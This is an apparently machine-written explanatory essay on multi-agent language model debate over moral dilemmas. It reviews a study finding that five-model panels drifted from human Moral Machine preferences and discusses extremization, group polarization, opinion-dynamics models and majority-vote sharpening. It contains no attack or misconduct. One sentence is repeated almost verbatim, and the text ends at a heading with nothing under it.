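# Assigning Roles and Adding Human Feedback to Keep Language Model Deliberation from Drifting to Extreme Moral Positions

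## How groups of language models deliberate, and where the proposal comes from

In multi-agent debate, several large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Researchers have mostly used it on questions with a correct answer, where it can raise accuracy. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer to check against, and a group of models that discusses one can end with a stronger or simpler position than its members held at the start.

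*The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* reports a study at the University of Groningen in which Todorov, Müller and colleagues had five models discuss 1,000 dilemmas about self-driving cars. The group's decisions were further from human preferences than the models' first votes. The researchers called this pattern "debate-induced extremization" and suggested that assigned roles, human feedback or diversity requirements might prevent it. Judging that suggestion requires knowing what happens in such a discussion and how researchers quantify a moral position.

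### One deliberation, step by step

A deliberation protocol is the set of rules for a discussion among models. It determines which models speak and in what order, what information each model receives, when the discussion stops, and how individual positions become the group's answer. The Groningen protocol is a simple example.

A program sends all five models the same description of a dilemma with two options, A and B. Each model privately returns a vote and a written reason. If all five votes agree, that vote stands. Otherwise the models see one another's votes and reasons and discuss the dilemma for up to five rounds. On every turn, a model repeats or changes its vote and writes a new justification in light of what the others wrote. The program ends the discussion early if the vote becomes unanimous, and that vote becomes the group's decision. The main text gives no rule for discussions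 that never reach unanimity, but an appendix describes one of them as "ending in a majority vote".

The protocol also includes the instructions that every model receives beforehand. In this case, the instructions were to aim "to collectively converge to the best answer", which pushes the models towards agreement before any of them has argued anything.

In one of the published transcripts, two boys and a girl are crossing on red in front of the car, while two elderly men and an elderly woman cross on green in the other lane. Option A is to drive on and kill the children, and option B is to swerve and kill the elderly pedestrians. Four models voted for A, mostly because the children were breaking the law. The fifth, Qwen, voted for B, even though its rationale argued against swerving. In the first round of discussion, Qwen made a better case for B, that children bear less responsibility for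 what they do, but no model changed its vote. In the second round, Qwen switched to A and began its justification by noting that most of the others had converged there. It is unclear from the transcript whether Qwen switched because of the other models' arguments or because it was outnumbered.

Other researchers have varied each of these steps. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *MALLM*, built a software framework that separates the participants, the format of the discussion and the decision protocol, so that an experimenter can change one and hold the others still. In one of its formats every model reads every message; in another, each model reads only the last message in a chain. On a set of reasoning questions, groups with full visibility agreed after 1.75 turns on average and groups in a chain after 2.61. (The Groningen paper is not quite consistent on this point: it speaks of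 the full transcript in one place and of a summary of the previous round in another. Anyone rebuilding the experiment would have to choose.)

Speaking order affects models' moral verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, gave models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When two models answered simultaneously, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in 3.1% of dilemmas against one partner and 0.6% against another. When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 conformed strongly to verdicts already given. How readily a model changes its verdict can therefore depend on the protocol, and results from one protocol may not reflect a general tendency of the model.

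As for when to stop, a fixed number of rounds is the usual answer. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) instead adapts Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of answers is, and ends the debate at a threshold. In its standard form the measure is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of models holding position i. Five models split three to two have an entropy of 0.97, a four-to-one split gives 0.72, and unanimity gives 0.

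Finally, a decision rule turns the individual positions into the group's answer. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate on legal questions, first requires unanimity, the most demanding rule, and falls back on a supermajority at the turn limit. The framework of Becker and colleagues also includes votes in which models approve several answers, rank them or spread points across them. Alternatively, one model can act as a judge, reading all the solutions and picking or writing the final one. In the experiments Kaesberg and colleagues ran with this framework for *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), a tied vote led to another round.

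*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) kept the models and prompts fixed and changed only the protocol. In two rounds of debate, three fairly small models forecast how news events would affect US inflation. Convergence was measured as the share of the initial variance in their forecasts that had disappeared by the end. Under one protocol, a judge model ranked the speakers after the first round and silenced the lowest-ranked one in the second. This raised convergence by 0.288, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a similar protocol without ranking or silencing. Some of the gain may arise because silencing a speaker leaves fewer forecasts that can differ, which means a group can converge because of its rules even if no one has persuaded anyone.

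### Where a role or a person can enter

A role is text added to a model's instructions. One kind, the moral-view role, is an instruction to argue from an ethical theory or a stakeholder's standpoint. The Uehiro Oxford Institute describes a panel of this kind on rationing ventilators, in which one persona represents disability justice, another utilitarian efficiency and another frontline nursing.

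A dissent role tells a model to challenge whatever the group is converging on. The "critical" reply style in Becker and colleagues' framework is similar. It tells models to look for weaknesses and question assumptions, but it applies to every participant and does not single out the emerging consensus. A procedural role runs or judges the discussion without defending a moral view. The judge just described is one example, and a moderator who changes the speaking order would be another. Becker and colleagues sketch such a moderator for others to build.

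Human input covers any contribution by people: comments, votes, rankings, or a decision at the end. Roles and human input can enter at these points:

| Step | What a role could do | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Private first answers | Give each model a different moral view to argue from | Choose which views the panel must include |
| Sharing of reasons | Have a moderator decide who reads what | Add reasons of their own to the shared record |
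| Rounds of revision | Have a dissenter attack the emerging agreement | Comment on the arguments or rank them |
| Stopping rule | Have a moderator check for unanswered objections | Ask for another round, or call a halt |
| Decision rule | Have a judge choose or write the answer | Vote alongside the models, or decide alone |

The Groningen experiment used none of these. All five models had the same instructions, and no person took part in their deliberation.

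Some systems do include people, but often with the roles reversed. In the Habermas Machine, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* discusses, people with different viewpoints give their opinions and a model drafts statements of their common ground. In the Groningen set-up, the models would argue and a person would come in from outside. Success with the Habermas Machine is therefore only indirect evidence about whether the Groningen set-up would work.

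### The Moral Machine: choosing whom a car spares

Much of the evidence comes from a test that Awad and colleagues (2018) devised for people in *The Moral Machine experiment*. In this online game, a self-driving car cannot avoid an accident, and the player chooses between two outcomes, each fatal to a different party. The parties differ in age, gender, fitness, social status, number and species (humans or pets). The scenes also vary in whether the car must swerve, whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The game collected almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people.

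Researchers summarise these choices with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much one attribute changes the probability that a player spares a party, averaged over all the other attributes. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives the example of an AMCE of 0.49 for sparing the younger, meaning that players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a younger party than an older one. If every dilemma set one younger party against one older party, players would spare the younger in about 75 cases out of 100 and the older in about 25.

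*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) explains that the scale runs from −1 to 1, where zero means that the attribute makes no systematic difference and a negative value means a preference for the opposite attribute. Someone who always spared the younger party in the same dilemmas would score 1. An AMCE of 0.49 is a strong preference with plenty of exceptions.

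Takemoto gave the test to individual language models in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), and Todorov and colleagues follow that design. They split each dilemma into its two parties and fit, for one attribute at a time,

Y = β₀ + β₁X + ε.

Here Y indicates whether the decision favoured a party, X indicates whether that party had the attribute, and ε is the error. The coefficient β₁ is the AMCE. Weights correct for the scenario generator producing some kinds of scene more often than others.

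The AMCEs computed from people's individual answers form the human baseline. The distance from the human baseline is the mean absolute difference between the models' AMCEs and the human ones, over the nine attributes:

D = (1/9) Σ |AMCE(models) − AMCE(people)|.

A lower number means a closer match. Takemoto and *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) instead use Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. With nine attributes, the Euclidean distance is always at least three times as large as the mean absolute difference, so the two measures cannot be compared directly.

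There are two reasons to be somewhat cautious about the baseline. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that people appear to want lives treated unequally because of the game's format. A player who must choose between an old man and a young woman cannot answer that age and sex should not count. The baseline also records what people chose alone, and no comparable data exist on what they would choose after a discussion. A group of models that moves away from the baseline has become less like the game's players, but Todorov and colleagues decline to say that its decisions were morally worse.

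When a dilemma allows only the answers A or B, a group cannot give a "more extreme" answer to it. The shift appears only across many dilemmas, when a group that tended to choose one kind of answer comes to choose it almost every time.

### Sacrificial dilemmas: rating a harm from 1 to 7

The other common test, the sacrificial dilemma, does have degrees. It describes someone who can harm one person to benefit more people, for instance by pushing one person to their death to save five. Utilitarian judgments are based on the total welfare that results, so they tend to accept the harm. Deontological judgments are based on duties and rules, such as the rule against killing, that hold even when breaking them would do more good.

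Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked models to rate how acceptable the harmful decision was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 meaning neither. They treat a higher rating as more utilitarian. Their dilemmas include personal ones, with direct harm such as the push, and impersonal ones, with harm caused through a switch or some other mechanism.

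The protocol differs from the Groningen one in what counts as the starting position. Two or three copies of the same model discuss a dilemma for six rounds, aiming for consensus, and end each message with a rating. Each copy then writes a reflection that it is told the others will not see. The copies give no private answer before the discussion, so the group's ratings are compared with those the same model gives alone in a separate run. Overall, the groups gave higher ratings than the lone models, a rise known as the Utilitarian Boost.

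Their sample dialogue concerns a parent in wartime who must hand over one of two children for lethal experiments or lose both. The first copy rated handing over one child at 2. The second read that message and gave it 3, and the next ratings were 4, 5 and 5. In each reply, the copy praised the previous message and added another reason for leniency, and neither copy ever argued for a lower score. This is only one dialogue, chosen as an illustration, but it shows why someone would want to add a dissenter.

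### The proposal and its status

The Groningen researchers make the proposal in a single sentence of their paper's conclusion. They write that future research should investigate whether changes to the protocol "such as assigning roles, introducing human feedback, or implementing diversity requirements" can keep the benefits of collective reasoning and avoid extremization. They do not specify which roles, whose feedback, or when in the discussion the feedback should arrive, and they do not define a diversity requirement. Their five models already came from different developers, so they presumably mean something that preserves disagreement during the debate, and elsewhere they do call for "diversity-preserving constraints". They tested none of the three changes in their experiments.

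The authors also suggest using "impostor agents" that deliberately argue for positions they would not normally choose. These agents resemble a dissent role, but their purpose would be to measure how stubborn and how persuasive models are. The same set-up could presumably also test a safeguard.

The paper is student work. Müller, one of its four authors, lists it in a CV of February 2026 as a project for the course "Design of Multi-Agent Systems", separately from the publications. The experiment is still worth considering because its code is public and the paper describes its methods in detail. But since this is a course project, its proposal deserves only the weight of a sensible idea for a next project. Keshmirian and colleagues, whose paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, also recommend work on "adversarial or dissenting voices". They suggest experiments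 with assigned starting positions too, and warn that these could strengthen the Utilitarian Boost as well as weaken it.

In the Groningen sentence, "human feedback" most naturally means text or a vote that people add to a single discussion, because the sentence lists it among modifications to a deliberation protocol. Such feedback doesn't change the model's internal parameters. In machine learning, however, the phrase usually refers to training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and the developer uses those comparisons to adjust its parameters, which affects every later conversation.

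The same judgment can steer a single debate or help train the models. In Zargari Marandi's experiment, a judge model scored two drafts of every contribution and the program kept the better one. The scores affected only that debate, but Zargari Marandi points out that such scores could also be used as rewards in training. A person's scores would work the same way. If someone objects in round two that the models have left out the children's age, the objection can change that group's decision, but it won't carry over to the next dilemma unless somebody adds it to the models' instructions.

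## What extremization means and when it is a fault

Extremization occurs when a group's position moves further toward one end of a scale than its members' starting positions. Applying this definition requires a neutral point on the scale and a starting position for comparison. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) covers the simplest case, which compares two probabilities and uses one half as the neutral point. A probability q extremizes p if p is above one half and q is closer to 1 than p is, or if p is below one half and q is closer to 0.

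Extremization can be defined in two ways for a group, because its members may start from different positions. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the starting positions measured from neutral, x̄ their average, and y the position where the group ends. The group has extremized in the weak sense if |y| > |x̄|, meaning that it ends further from neutral than the average starting position. It has extremized in the strong sense if y also falls outside the range of starting positions, so that the group ends at a more extreme position than any member started from.

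The "debate-induced extremization" in the Groningen study is almost entirely of the weak kind. Nearly all the final AMCEs that Todorov and colleagues report fall within the range of the five models' initial AMCEs. On species, for example, the models began far apart and ended close to the initial position of the one model that had always spared humans.

### Four things people confuse with it

Social psychologists use the term group polarization when discussion strengthens a group's existing leaning. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) describes how they discovered it. Management students had to say how much risk someone should accept, for instance in leaving a secure job for a new company that might fail. Twelve of thirteen groups became more willing to take risks after discussion. Other problems, such as whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain, reliably moved groups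 toward caution, which counted against the early explanation that groups generally favor risk. The direction of the shift depended on the group's initial leaning, and groups that leaned further also moved further.

Sunstein gives two explanations for the shift. One is social comparison, in which people who think of themselves as fairly bold discover that others are bolder and adjust to keep their place. The other is the argument pool. A group that leans one way mostly produces arguments for that side, so each member hears new reasons to go further and few to turn back. Learning the others' positions without discussion produced about half the shift that discussion did. That fits social comparison, but Sunstein notes that other people's positions may also be informative in themselves. Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019) adds a third mechanism, corroboration,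 in which people become surer of a view because others share it. Plain conformity is a poor explanation, since it would pull members toward the middle of the group.

Even among people, the effect has exceptions. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) mention an event in Colorado where liberal groups moved left and conservative groups moved right, but also recent work in which like-minded groups with the right structure became less polarized. Sunstein discusses the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls, in which mixed groups received written materials before talking. The share of English participants who thought sending more offenders to prison would prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%, against their initial leaning.

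Language models do not reliably reproduce group polarization either. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, gave four model participants starting ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3 and let them talk until they agreed. In the human experiment being simulated, people's ratings had become more extreme. The models' average shifted by only −0.09 points over 24 set-ups, and in 21 of them the group ended between 1 and 2. Telling the models to speak their minds instead of settling in the middle made the discussions two and a half times as long but barely changed the ratings.

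By contrast, *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) found that discussion among simulated advisers tended to strengthen their initial leanings. In one group, the leader ended up supporting a plan more strongly than any adviser did, but this reflected the leader's position before the discussion. The group left its starting range, as extremization in the strong sense requires, only if the leader doesn't count as a member.

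Homogenization is the loss of differences between members' positions, whichever way the group moves. Liu and colleagues' groups homogenized without becoming more extreme, since members who began up to three points apart mostly finished near the middle. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) found homogenization and extremization together. They had 25 copies of a small model, each with a persona such as a nurse or a retiree, discuss abortion, immigration and two other contested topics for ten rounds. They also ran each group's 25 personas alone, with each rereading only its own earlier text.

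The solo runs are valuable because they show how much the personas' positions change without a group. The variance in those positions fell by 44% in the solo runs and by 70% to 86% in the groups, depending on who could read whom, so much of what looks like group influence was the model reverting to its own tendencies. The two conditions differed more sharply in extremity. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is a pole, the average distance from neutral began at 0.70, fell to 0.60 in the solo runs and rose to 0.78 in the groups. In 53 of 108 group runs, every persona that still held a position was on the same side. This was not group polarization in Sunstein's sense, though, because the groups began evenly balanced and had no initial leaning to strengthen.

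A shift in one fixed direction also differs from polarization. The Utilitarian Boost, for example, is a rise in acceptance of harm regardless of where the group began. A group that goes from strongly opposed to mildly opposed has shifted in that direction while becoming more moderate. To tell a fixed shift from polarization, researchers need to compare at least two sets of groups that start out leaning opposite ways. The risk experiments needed their cautious cases for the same reason.

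Finally, distance from a human average measures agreement with people, which is not necessarily related to how extreme a position is. For instance, the Groningen group moved away from the human baseline on social status because its preference for sparing high-status people became weaker. The table below shows how these properties can vary separately in four invented groups, on a scale from −3 to +3 where people's average is +2.

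| Start | End | Past the starting average? | Past the starting range? | Less spread? | Distance from people, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | No | No | Yes | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 0.5, 1 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | No | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.5, 0 |

The group in the last row extremized in the strong sense and ended exactly where people are.

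### The range test

The strong sense of extremization has a formal test, which comes from mathematical models of how opinions spread. In the DeGroot model, each member repeatedly moves part of the way toward its neighbours' opinions:

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + ε Σⱼ (xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)).

Here xᵢ(k) is member i's opinion in round k, the sum runs over the members whose opinions i can see, and ε is a small step size. The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds stubbornness by making each new opinion a mixture of the DeGroot result and the member's starting opinion xᵢ(0).

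If the steps are small enough, both rules only ever take weighted averages, and a weighted average cannot be larger than the largest number in it or smaller than the smallest. Hence, for every member and every round,

min xⱼ(0) ≤ xᵢ(k) ≤ max xⱼ(0).

When opinions are probabilities spread over several answers, the convex hull of the starting opinions is the set of all their weighted averages. If an opinion ends up outside the hull, something other than averaging took place.

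The converse doesn't hold. Averaging can produce extremization in the weak sense if the most extreme member is also the most stubborn, because the others then move much more than that member does. Sunstein makes the same point about groups that must be unanimous. The test is also useless when the starting opinions already cover the scale. Fadel and colleagues assigned positions from one pole to the other, so the 21 runs in which everyone finished at a single pole count as staying in range, even though that is about as extreme as a group can get.

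Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, ran the test on a task with correct answers. Three copies of a model received a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for their five likeliest diseases. In each of five further rounds, every copy reread its own last answer and that of one neighbour and then revised. In one run on a Covid case, the probability of the correct diagnosis climbed from 0.60 to 0.93, above anything that any copy had said at the start. To account for such runs they propose the equation

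xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) − α Σⱼ (xᵢ(k) − xⱼ(k)) − βᵢ (xᵢ(k) − bᵢ).

The first term is the copy's current opinion. The second is the pull of its neighbours, with strength α, as in the DeGroot model. The third is a pull of strength βᵢ toward a fixed point bᵢ, the hidden anchor, which represents the opinion the model tends toward because of its training, regardless of its neighbours' opinions. The equation reduces to the DeGroot model when βᵢ is zero and to the Friedkin-Johnsen model when bᵢ equals the starting opinion.

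Suppose every copy starts at 0.60, with an anchor at 0.95 and βᵢ at 0.34, about the strength Pokharel and Dantu estimate. The neighbours agree, so the second term is zero, and the next opinion is 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.35 ≈ 0.72. The group has moved outside its initial range of opinions in one step, although no copy has persuaded another.

They estimated the anchors from the recorded opinions of 30 runs per model, then checked whether an equation fitted to some runs could predict the changes in another run. In the prediction column below, 1 is a perfect score, and a negative score is worse than always guessing the average change.

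| Model | Runs leaving the range by more than 0.10 | Average overshoot | Typical distance of anchor outside the range | Prediction score, anchor model against DeGroot | Correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 against 0.05 | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 against 0.10 | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.94 against 0.13 | 57% |

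The anchor was nearly equally strong in all three models. Its location differed, and only Llama's was far from where the copies began. So the evidence for hidden anchors comes mostly from one model on ten medical cases, as Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge. They also concede that the anchor is weakly identified and that nobody has found it inside the model.

The threshold also affects the result. With a margin of 0.02 instead of 0.10, all three models left the range in about 75% of runs, but this is close to what random variation would produce. The test compares fifteen later values with three starting ones, and the highest of eighteen random draws falls among the last fifteen five times out of six. Llama's larger overshoots are harder to explain by chance.

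Leaving the range is neither an error in itself nor a sign of quality. When models left it in these runs, they moved toward the correct diagnosis, because Pokharel and Dantu measured these moves by the probability of that answer. But Llama left the range most often and had the lowest accuracy.

### Sharpening without any discussion

The range test assumes that the group's answer is some kind of average. A majority vote is not an average, and its result can fall outside the range even before any discussion.

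Take five voters who each save the human over the animal with probability 0.8, independently of one another. The majority saves the human whenever at least three of them do:

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94.

As an AMCE, each voter's preference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the majority's is about 0.88. Majority voting has turned a preference with many exceptions into something close to a rule, even though no voter changed their mind. An experimenter who compared the group's decisions with the pooled individual votes would see extremization in the strong sense and might well attribute it to the debate.

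Whether this sharpening is welcome depends on what the 0.8 stands for. If it is each voter's chance of being right, the sharpening is welcome, and the calculation is Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for majority voting. It is also welcome if the other 20% are careless slips, because the vote removes them. If the voters instead make exceptions for a shared reason, such as the humans crossing illegally, they make them in the same dilemmas, so their votes are no longer independent and the majority keeps the exceptions. But the majority removes an exception that one voter makes on principle and the other four do not share, which is a loss if the group is supposed to represent a range of moral views.

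### When a group should be surer than its members

Probabilities of being right raise a further possibility, that a group ought to end up outside its starting range. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call this synergy. Their example, which they take from the philosopher David Christensen, is a doctor who is 97% sure of a drug dosage and learns that an equally good colleague has independently arrived at 96%. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less sure, on hearing that a colleague agrees. Their own rule, Upco (short for "updating on the credences of others"), multiplies instead:

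p = p₁p₂…pₙ / [p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)].

For the two doctors it gives 99.9%. The calculation for five people who are each 70% sure is easier in odds. Each person has odds of 7 to 3, and multiplying the five odds together gives 16,807 to 243, or about 69 to 1, so together they should be about 98.6% sure.

The result depends on two assumptions. First, everyone must have thought the claim as likely as not before looking at any evidence. If they had all started at 70% and stayed there, nobody would have learned anything, and the group should stay at 70%. Second, the five pieces of evidence must be independent. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) says that, for opinions about objective chance, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. If all five people read the same document and judged it the same way, there is no further evidence to add, and the right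 answer is still 70%. If their evidence only partly overlaps, the right answer is usually between 70% and the result for independent evidence.

Forecasters use this reasoning deliberately. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain that averaged probabilities match reality better after being pushed toward 0 or 1. One reason is that a forecaster whose true opinion is 95% has much more room to err downward than upward, so random errors drag the average toward one half. A common correction raises the odds to a power greater than one; squaring them, for example, turns 70% into about 84%.

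How much to extremize an average forecast depends on how much the forecasters' information differs. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average of a team that works closely together needs little extremizing, while forecasts from widely different sources need a lot. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) adds that teams of the best forecasters often need none, because their forecasts have already converged close to the ideal one. So if a discussion pools scattered information, its members should be more confident afterward than they were before.

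Five copies of one model are unlikely to gain this benefit, since they share their training and the description of the dilemma. Models from different companies may do better, but perhaps not by much. Fadel and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models, which gave the same wrong answers far more often than expected by chance. Forecasters can also wait for the event and find out whether they extremized too much, a check that moral deliberation lacks.

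### The argument that the shift is a fault

The case for safeguards against extremization needs an argument roughly like this:

1. The group's decisions are further from people's average judgment than its members' decisions were.
2. People's average judgment is the right standard.
3. The group moved because of social pressure, and not because of reasons.
4. So the protocol should prevent the move.

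Todorov and colleagues defend the first claim and part of the third. They do not rely on the second, since they decline to call the group's decisions morally worse, but the argument is incomplete without it.

The claim about distance is the easiest to test, but the result depends on whether "its members" means their pooled first votes or a typical member. Pooling lets errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the pooled votes can never be further from people's votes than the members' votes are on average. In the Groningen study, four of the five models were further from the human baseline than the pool was. Comparing the group with the pool therefore makes the debate look worse than comparing it with a typical member would. The claim can also be true when the debate did not cause the distance. If people save the human in 80% of cases, as each of the five voters above does, every voter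 matches them perfectly, but the majority still saves the human more often than that.

The second claim fails on hard cases. Suppose three models rate from 1 to 7 whether a surgeon may kill a healthy patient to save five others with the organs, and that people's average rating is 2.5. The models start at 1, 2 and 2. After one model generates the objection that nobody could safely enter a hospital if this were allowed, all three settle on 1. The group has moved to the end of the scale and further from people's average, but many careful moral philosophers would defend the absolute prohibition it reached. Calling this a malfunction would require showing that the prohibition is wrong, and the fact that it is absolute is not evidence of that. Sunstein concedes the general point about human groups when he writes that polarization probably helped fuel the movement against slavery.

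Another weakness of the average is that it may show a moderate preference that no player holds. The AMCE of 0.49 for sparing the young would result if 49% of players always spared the younger party and the rest tossed a coin. A model that applied a graded preference in every dilemma would then match the average but resemble none of the players. Closeness to people is also a doubtful aim for some attributes. When the Groningen group gave less weight to social status, it scored worse on the distance measure, though anyone who thinks a doctor's life and a homeless person's life matter equally would call the change progress.

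Still, a weaker version of the second claim is defensible, namely that machines making decisions that affect the public should not drift away from what the public accepts unless the drift can be justified. On this reading, a group's final position needs a justification only if it is far from the human average.

On this reading, a group has to justify its final position only if that position is far from the human average.

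Some evidence supports the claim about social pressure, since a model in the initial minority was far more likely to switch in the Groningen debates. But pressure alone should lead a balanced group to compromise. When Liu and colleagues told their four participants that they would rather not delay the group, the ratings moved 0.23 points toward the centre. Pressure produces extremes when the majority is already near one, or when the rules require unanimity and the extreme members refuse to change their positions.

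Pokharel and Dantu's anchors and the solo runs of Fadel and colleagues both suggest a third possible cause besides pressure and reasons, which is that the model's own disposition reasserts itself as the conversation goes on. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *The Deliberative Illusion*, where they gave models different facts about ethical and news issues and tracked which facts survived. Discussion erased up to 72% of the facts that mattered most, and the final positions still reflected what the underlying model was inclined to think. When a group has lost most of its relevant facts, the weight of those facts does not explain its shift.

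The distinction between pressure and reasons is also less sharp than the argument requires. Disagreement from four independent judges is a reason to reconsider, as the doctors' case shows. That no longer holds if the judges are copies of each other, or if three of them are only repeating what they read from the fourth. A group member who responds only to arguments can still be misled if all the available arguments favour one side. Sunstein describes an experiment in which groups had to choose the best of three job candidates and each member had only part of the information. Almost no group chose correctly, because members shared information that favoured the emerging winner and withheld the rest.

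The protocol should therefore prevent a group from counting one consideration five times, or from leaving out facts that weigh against its favourite answer. A rule that penalised every move toward the end of the scale would stop the group from reaching "never" in the surgeon case, and would protect a middle position however bad the arguments for it were. Sunstein's remedy for human groups is to make sure that no single view is repeated so much that members can no longer assess its reasonable competitors. He does not think every view deserves a hearing, and gives the view that slavery was good as an example of one that doesn't. Someone who assigns a dissenter to a panel of models must also judge which objections are worth raising.

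## The five-model experiment on self-driving car dilemmas

Todorov and colleagues assembled a panel of five models: xAI's Grok 4 Fast, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek's chat model. They chose models from several developers to make shared biases less likely. They also tried Mistral Medium and Gemini Flash, but dropped them because they routinely left out the required vote.

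A program generated 1,000 dilemmas, each built around one of six contrasts: social value (195 dilemmas), species (175), age (167), number of lives (155), gender (155) and fitness (153). It randomized the other circumstances, such as who was crossing legally. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero. The models spoke in random order, though the paper is inconsistent about whether the order changed every round or only with each new dilemma.

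All five models agreed on their first private vote in 364 dilemmas. They debated the other 636 and reached unanimity in 583 of those, for 94.7% unanimity overall. Most debates were short, with 65 ending after one round and 349 after two.

The models agreed immediately in 63% of the dilemmas about number of lives, 45% of those about species, 37% for gender, 31% for social value, 22% for fitness and 21% for age. These rates are converted from the researchers' six percentages for early agreement, which are highest for number of lives (26.9%) and lowest for fitness (9.3%). The six percentages add up to 100, so they must be shares of the 364 early agreements, not rates for each contrast. The 63% rate also explains why the median debate about number of lives lasted zero rounds, which would be impossible if the models had agreed immediately in only 27% of those dilemmas.

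The group's decisions were farther from the human baseline than the pooled first votes were, at a distance of 0.315 compared with 0.209. The researchers had expected the opposite.

### How each preference moved

The researchers give each model's AMCEs before and after the debates. Since all five models answered the same dilemmas, averaging their first-vote AMCEs gives the AMCE of the pooled votes. For species, the calculation is

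(1.000 + 0.541 + 0.139 + 0.477 + 0.917) / 5 = 0.615.

For species, the reported distance between the pooled votes and people is 0.030, which implies an AMCE of 0.585 for people. The same method gives people an AMCE of 0.497 for age, close to the 0.49 that Awad and colleagues published. The table uses this method for all nine attributes.

| Attribute (a positive value favours) | Models' first votes | Models' final votes | People | Distance before | Distance after |
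|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species (humans) | 0.615 | 0.966 | 0.585 | 0.030 | 0.368 |
| Law (people crossing legally) | −0.405 | −0.626 | 0.353 | 0.758 | 0.995 |
| Number (more lives) | 0.715 | 0.899 | 0.651 | 0.064 | 0.258 |
| Social status (higher status) | 0.335 | 0.171 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.169 |
| Relation to the car (pedestrians) | −0.378 | −0.472 | 0.097 | 0.475 | 0.578 |
| Fitness (fitter people) | 0.128 | 0.063 | 0.160 | 0.032 | 0.095 |
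| Intervention (staying on course) | 0.118 | 0.155 | 0.061 | 0.057 | 0.085 |
| Age (younger people) | 0.156 | 0.238 | 0.497 | 0.341 | 0.280 |
| Gender (women) | 0.007 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 0.112 | 0.005 |
| Average | | | | 0.209 | 0.315 |

(The last column comes from the group's decisions, one per dilemma, and the third from the five models' final votes. These differ slightly because 53 debates ended without agreement.)

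Seven of the nine preferences moved away from zero, so the name "extremization" is fair as a description of the overall direction. But it is a poor explanation of why the group became less like people. Compare three attributes, using the models' final votes:

- Species: the distance went from |0.615 − 0.585| = 0.030 to |0.966 − 0.585| = 0.381. The preference became stronger and less human-like.
- Age: it went from |0.156 − 0.497| = 0.341 to |0.238 − 0.497| = 0.259. The preference became stronger and more human-like.
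- Social status: it went from |0.335 − 0.345| = 0.010 to |0.171 − 0.345| = 0.174. The preference became weaker and less human-like.

Gender showed the same pattern as age, and fitness the same pattern as social status. So on four of the nine attributes, the group's preferences became either more extreme and closer to people's, or less extreme and further from people's. A safeguard that pulled preferences back toward zero would have made the group less human-like on age and gender, and would not have restored the lost preference on status.

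Restoring it may not be desirable. People in Bigman and Gray's studies overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore gender, age and status. By that standard, the group improved on status and got worse on gender, the opposite of how it scored here.

The researchers say the debates reduced nuanced views to rules such as "always save humans". That description fits the final preference on species and roughly fits the one on number of lives, but the other preferences are well short of absolute, and several are slight. The researchers also suggest that quick agreement leads to extremes while real disagreement keeps a group balanced, citing the improvement on age and gender. But models changed their votes more often on fitness (29.8% of votes) and social value (24.8%) than on gender (19.7%), and the group moved away from human preferences on both fitness and social status.

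### A probable sign error

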